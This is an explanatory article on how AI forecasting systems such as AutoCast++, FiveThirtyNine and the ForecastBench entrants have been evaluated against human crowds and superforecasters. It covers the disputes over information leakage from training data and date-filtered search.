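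The largest version got 67.9% on true/false questions and 44.1% on multiple-choice ones, with a numerical error of 19.8%. Its combined score works out to 46.1, which is 5.5 points above the best 2022 model and 36 points below the crowd. Yan and colleagues report a 48% improvement on multiple-choice questions in their abstract, but that figure is for the smallest models, whose accuracy rose from 29.6% to 43.8%. For the largest models, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 44.1%, a 23% improvement, and the numerical error hardly changed.

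To find out which changes mattered, Yan and colleagues added them separately to the smallest FiD Static:

| Version | True/false accuracy (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Numerical error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FiD Static | 62.0 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| With the crowd-based objective only | 62.5 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| With intervals for numbers only | 62.1 | 29.6 | 23.2 |
| With relevance ranking and summaries | 65.5 | 42.1 | 21.3 |
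| Full AutoCast++ | 66.7 | 43.8 | 19.8 |

Ranking and summarising account for most of the gain. The crowd-based objective helped a little by itself, but removing it from the full system barely reduced performance. This fits the 2022 finding that crowd forecasts did little to improve accuracy.

The benefits of the two GPT-3 steps, summarising and relevance ranking, also overlap. With intervals already in place, summaries alone brought multiple-choice accuracy to 42.3% and relevance ranking alone to 39.8%. When Yan and colleagues left the original FiD Static unchanged and only discarded articles with low retrieval scores, it reached 43.0%. Giving the model 100 ranked and summarised articles instead of 30 made it worse on all three question types. Irrelevant text therefore seems to have caused a large part of the original model's trouble. It may also explain why, on numerical questions, the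 smallest FiD Static did worse with news than T5 did without it.

The new system may leak information about outcomes. Yan and colleagues did not use newer language models as forecasters, to avoid leakage from their training text. But the "GPT-3" that ranks and summarises the articles is gpt-3.5-turbo, a later model than the original GPT-3, and they don't give its training cut-off. If its training text extends past 11 May 2021, when the test period begins, that text could include the answers to some of the questions. The model might then give high ratings to articles that pointed to the correct answer, or include later information in a summary.

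One of the summaries in the paper is slightly reassuring. It condenses a May 2019 article about a television pundit's prediction that the Milwaukee Bucks would win that year's basketball championship, and it contains no hint that they didn't. A proper check would repeat the experiment with a ranking model whose training text ends before the test period. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the 5.5-point gain comes from better reading and how much from hindsight.

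## Testing machine forecasters against people since Autocast

Steinhardt's group returned to the problem in 2024 with much stronger language models. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* describes a system built around GPT-4 and tested on 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting sites. The questions all opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' stated training cut-offs. The researchers first gave 14 models the questions without any news. Most had Brier scores no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, got 0.208, and the crowd got 0.149.

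### The GPT-4 system

The full system starts by writing search queries, some about the question and others about smaller questions that bear on it. For an election, the smaller questions might cover campaign finances and the state of the economy. Two news services return articles published between the question's opening and the forecast date. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the low-rated ones. GPT-3.5 then summarises the rest, and the forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries.

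Unlike Autocast's models, this system writes out its reasoning before answering. GPT-4 is prompted to restate the question, argue for and against the event, weigh the arguments and give a first probability. It must then check that probability for overconfidence and compare it with how often similar events have happened. The system averages six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from a fine-tuned GPT-4, using a method that reduces the influence of extreme values.

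For the fine-tuning, Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 written forecasts on older questions and kept only those that beat the crowd's Brier score. This filter favors overconfidence. If the crowd says 70% and the event happens, a forecast of 99% beats the crowd even if nothing justified it. The researchers therefore dropped forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's, which left 13,253, and averaged each one with the crowd's forecast. They trained GPT-4 on the newest 6,000.

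The system forecast each question on up to five preset dates. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, against the crowd's 0.149. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the system closed about 70% of the gap between that baseline and the crowd. It scored 0.206 without news or fine-tuning, 0.186 with news added, and 0.179 with both, so most of this improvement came from the news.

Halawi and colleagues say the system "nears" the crowd. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), FutureSearch objects that they call 0.02 a large margin in the same paper when a model beats the 50% guess, so being 0.03 behind the crowd should count as large too. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declares that interest, but its objection is good.

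The system scored slightly better than the crowd in some conditions. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240, a difference well within the margin of error. When Halawi and colleagues also required an early date and at least five relevant articles, the scores were 0.240 and 0.247. Only 22% of the forecasts met all these conditions, and both scores are close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, so neither forecaster was very informative. The system did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training taught GPT-4 to hedge.

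Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, gave a Brier score of 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone. Adding the system helped, even though it was the worse forecaster, because the two made partly different mistakes and some of these cancelled out. The Brier score of such an average equals the weighted average of the two scores minus 0.16 times the mean squared difference between the forecasts. Here the weighted average is 0.155, so the subtracted term must be about 0.009, which means that the system and the crowd typically differed by more than 20 percentage points. The gain of 0.003 over the crowd alone is small, though, and about as large as the standard error of either score.

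The crowd's accuracy was only 77.0%, compared with 92.4% on Autocast. Halawi and colleagues conclude that their questions were harder, and that their system's 71.5% is therefore clear progress on the 65.4% from 2022. But the accuracy figures from the two projects can't be compared directly. Autocast used the last crowd forecast before a question closed, while the newer figure averages over several dates, most of them soon after the question opened. Nearly two thirds of the newer questions also came from Polymarket and Manifold, two prediction markets that Autocast didn't use, and the crowd was right only 67.9% of the time on Manifold, compared with 86.6% on Metaculus.

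### Memory and search engines

Researchers who test models on past questions rely on the training cut-offs that developers publish. Paleka and colleagues consider this risky, because developers publish the dates only to warn users that a model's information may be out of date. GPT-4o, for example, gave its cut-off as October 2023 and responded that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cut-off was November 2023, it described their meeting of 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or using only events after the model's release.

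Search engines can also leak later information. Many researchers use Google's date filter to find articles from before a forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the cutoff set to each question's opening date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly suggested the answer or settled part of it. For 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

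One of their questions, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another ICBM before 2024. The filter let through a missile database from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that dated from 2017 but had been updated with launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a sidebar of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always help. A page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

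El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, on 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without articles, 0.242 with clean ones and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. They chose these questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model judged which pages leaked, though its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers.

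Search results can reflect later events even after later text is removed, because a search engine ranks old pages using what people care about now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began. They also warn that a model may find the human forecasts in its training text or through a search. A model that copies them will match the crowd without needing any forecasting ability.

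### The dispute over FiveThirtyNine

These problems were central to an argument in September 2024. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Two of them, Mazeika and Hendrycks, had worked on Autocast. The bot was GPT-4o with a search engine and a carefully written prompt, and had no special training. On 177 Metaculus questions it was 87.7% accurate, against 87.0% for the crowd. The researchers called it superhuman because they considered crowds mostly superhuman, and explained that they meant it was about as accurate as a crowd, not superior in every respect.

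The lead over the crowd is about one question in 177, so even a little leakage could explain it. Readers soon found leakage in date-limited searches. In the comments under *AI forecasting bots incoming* (2024), a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader reported searching for one of the test topics, an Israeli attack on Iran, with the date limit set to October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but doubted that they were reliable.

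Danny Halawi also reported that GPT-4o's knowledge included Mike Johnson's election as Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one of the original test questions. He ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023, and it got a Brier score of 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. Another commenter wanted someone to check the rerun before trusting it. If the result is right, the bot had some skill, but its score was only about halfway between that of a constant 50% forecast and the crowd's. FutureSearch added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after Phan and colleagues adjusted its raw forecasts, and suggested that they should have adjusted the crowd's in the same way.

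A member of the Metaculus team offered to pay the bot's running costs if its makers would enter it in a live contest.

### Newer work with dated news

Researchers still use past events, because live questions can take months to resolve and training a forecaster requires many answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* presents OpenForecaster, a model trained on questions generated from news articles. News articles can supply far more questions than tournaments, but the questions can reveal their own answers, as they did in ForecastQA. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing, according to Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*.

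When a model trains on past events, one training question can also reveal the answer to another, as Autocast's later questions could have done without the split by date. Paleka and colleagues point out that putting the training questions in date order prevents this, but the model then practices only short-range forecasting.

Wang and colleagues built a test called FABench, with 287 yes/no questions set at 1 July 2026, after the training cut-offs of the models they tested. Like Autocast, it has a fixed archive, with about 20 million news pages captured before that date. Models can also search the live web, but another language model checks each page first and withholds it if the text includes anything from after 1 July. It withheld 16% of the pages. The checker isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favour pages that point to the correct answer.

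News improved the scores of all eight models that could search. The archive alone provided about four fifths of the improvement. This is the most useful result for judging leakage, because pages captured before 1 July can't contain later events. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored the equivalent of a Brier score of about 0.17.

To compare models with people, Wang and colleagues used the 54 questions that had a matching market on Polymarket. With news, three of the eight models scored slightly better than the market price, but without it all eight did worse. The models did much better than Autocast's, though 54 questions are few and cover only the kinds of events that people bet on. On about a quarter of the full set, the models did worse on average than always forecasting 50%, with or without news. In one case, they followed published forecasts that had all overestimated a film's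 opening weekend.

The researchers wrote some of the questions after the outcomes were visible, which may have affected what they chose to ask. The set will also stop being a test of forecasting once developers train models on text from after July 2026. Wang and colleagues expect this and designed their system to produce new questions for later dates.

### ForecastBench

A live contest avoids leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced ForecastBench, which keeps adding new questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a computer generates the others from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people whom the company Good Judgment selected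 for their strong records.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a news search. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgment than the data questions, which favour a forecaster that can look up many numbers quickly.

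The superforecasters, however, had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The newest systems answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how the two groups would compare, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. It also argues that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data.

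Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy the markets. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. That doesn't show that Cassi's system does the same, but a system with access to market prices should have to beat them before anyone credits it with independent judgment.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

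Metaculus's FutureEval contest avoids relying on old human forecasts. Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records, answer some of the same questions as the bots during the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, the two groups shared 99 questions. Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the shared ones.

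A negative score means that the bot team was less accurate than the Pros:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The interval for that season is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such contests.

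The improvement since 2025 is well established, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. It is also so recent that *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review Metaculus published in May, came out before either of the 2026 results and reported that the Pros had won every comparison so far.

A high p-value doesn't show that the teams are equal. The summer result is compatible with the bots being several points worse than the Pros or several points better. To show equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, and then collect enough questions to rule out anything larger. FutureSearch criticises a 2024 paper, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, that set this limit at a Brier score difference of 0.081. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so someone who said 50% every time would have counted as its equal.

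Individual Pros also do better than individual bots. When Metaculus ranked forecasters individually, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The bot team's near-tie therefore depends partly on combining several good bots. Adding weaker bots lowers the team's score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is a looser test, in which bots and members of the public compete on the same leaderboard. On 20 August 2026, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares results like these to exhibition matches, although de Neufville works with a company that enters a bot.

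Rankings in the Cup can overstate the skill of a bot that answers every question. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the bottom half.

### Can a current model take the Autocast test?

A Metaculus question from 2022 is titled *When will an ML model achieve 90% of human-crowd performance on Autocast?* By September 2025, 31 people had taken part and the median forecast had moved from 2026 to February 2027. The question is due to stay open until 2032. On Autocast's combined score, 90% of the crowd's result would be about 74, and AutoCast++ reached 46.

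The models that now come close to the Pros might well score above 74 on Autocast, but the result would be hard to interpret because their training text covers the events in the questions. Autocast's archive limits which articles a model can look up but doesn't affect what it learned in training. Telling the model to ignore what it learned would have the same weakness as ForecastQA's human baseline. Unless the Metaculus question's terms exclude models trained on later text, such a model could resolve it by passing 74, which wouldn't be evidence of forecasting skill.

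A fair attempt at Autocast's questions would need a new model built with today's methods but trained only on text from before the questions opened. A reader of FutureSearch's article made a similar proposal in 2024, to train a large model on text from before 2014 and have it forecast the following decade. Training such a model would test current methods on Autocast's questions, but it would be expensive, and nobody would otherwise use the model.
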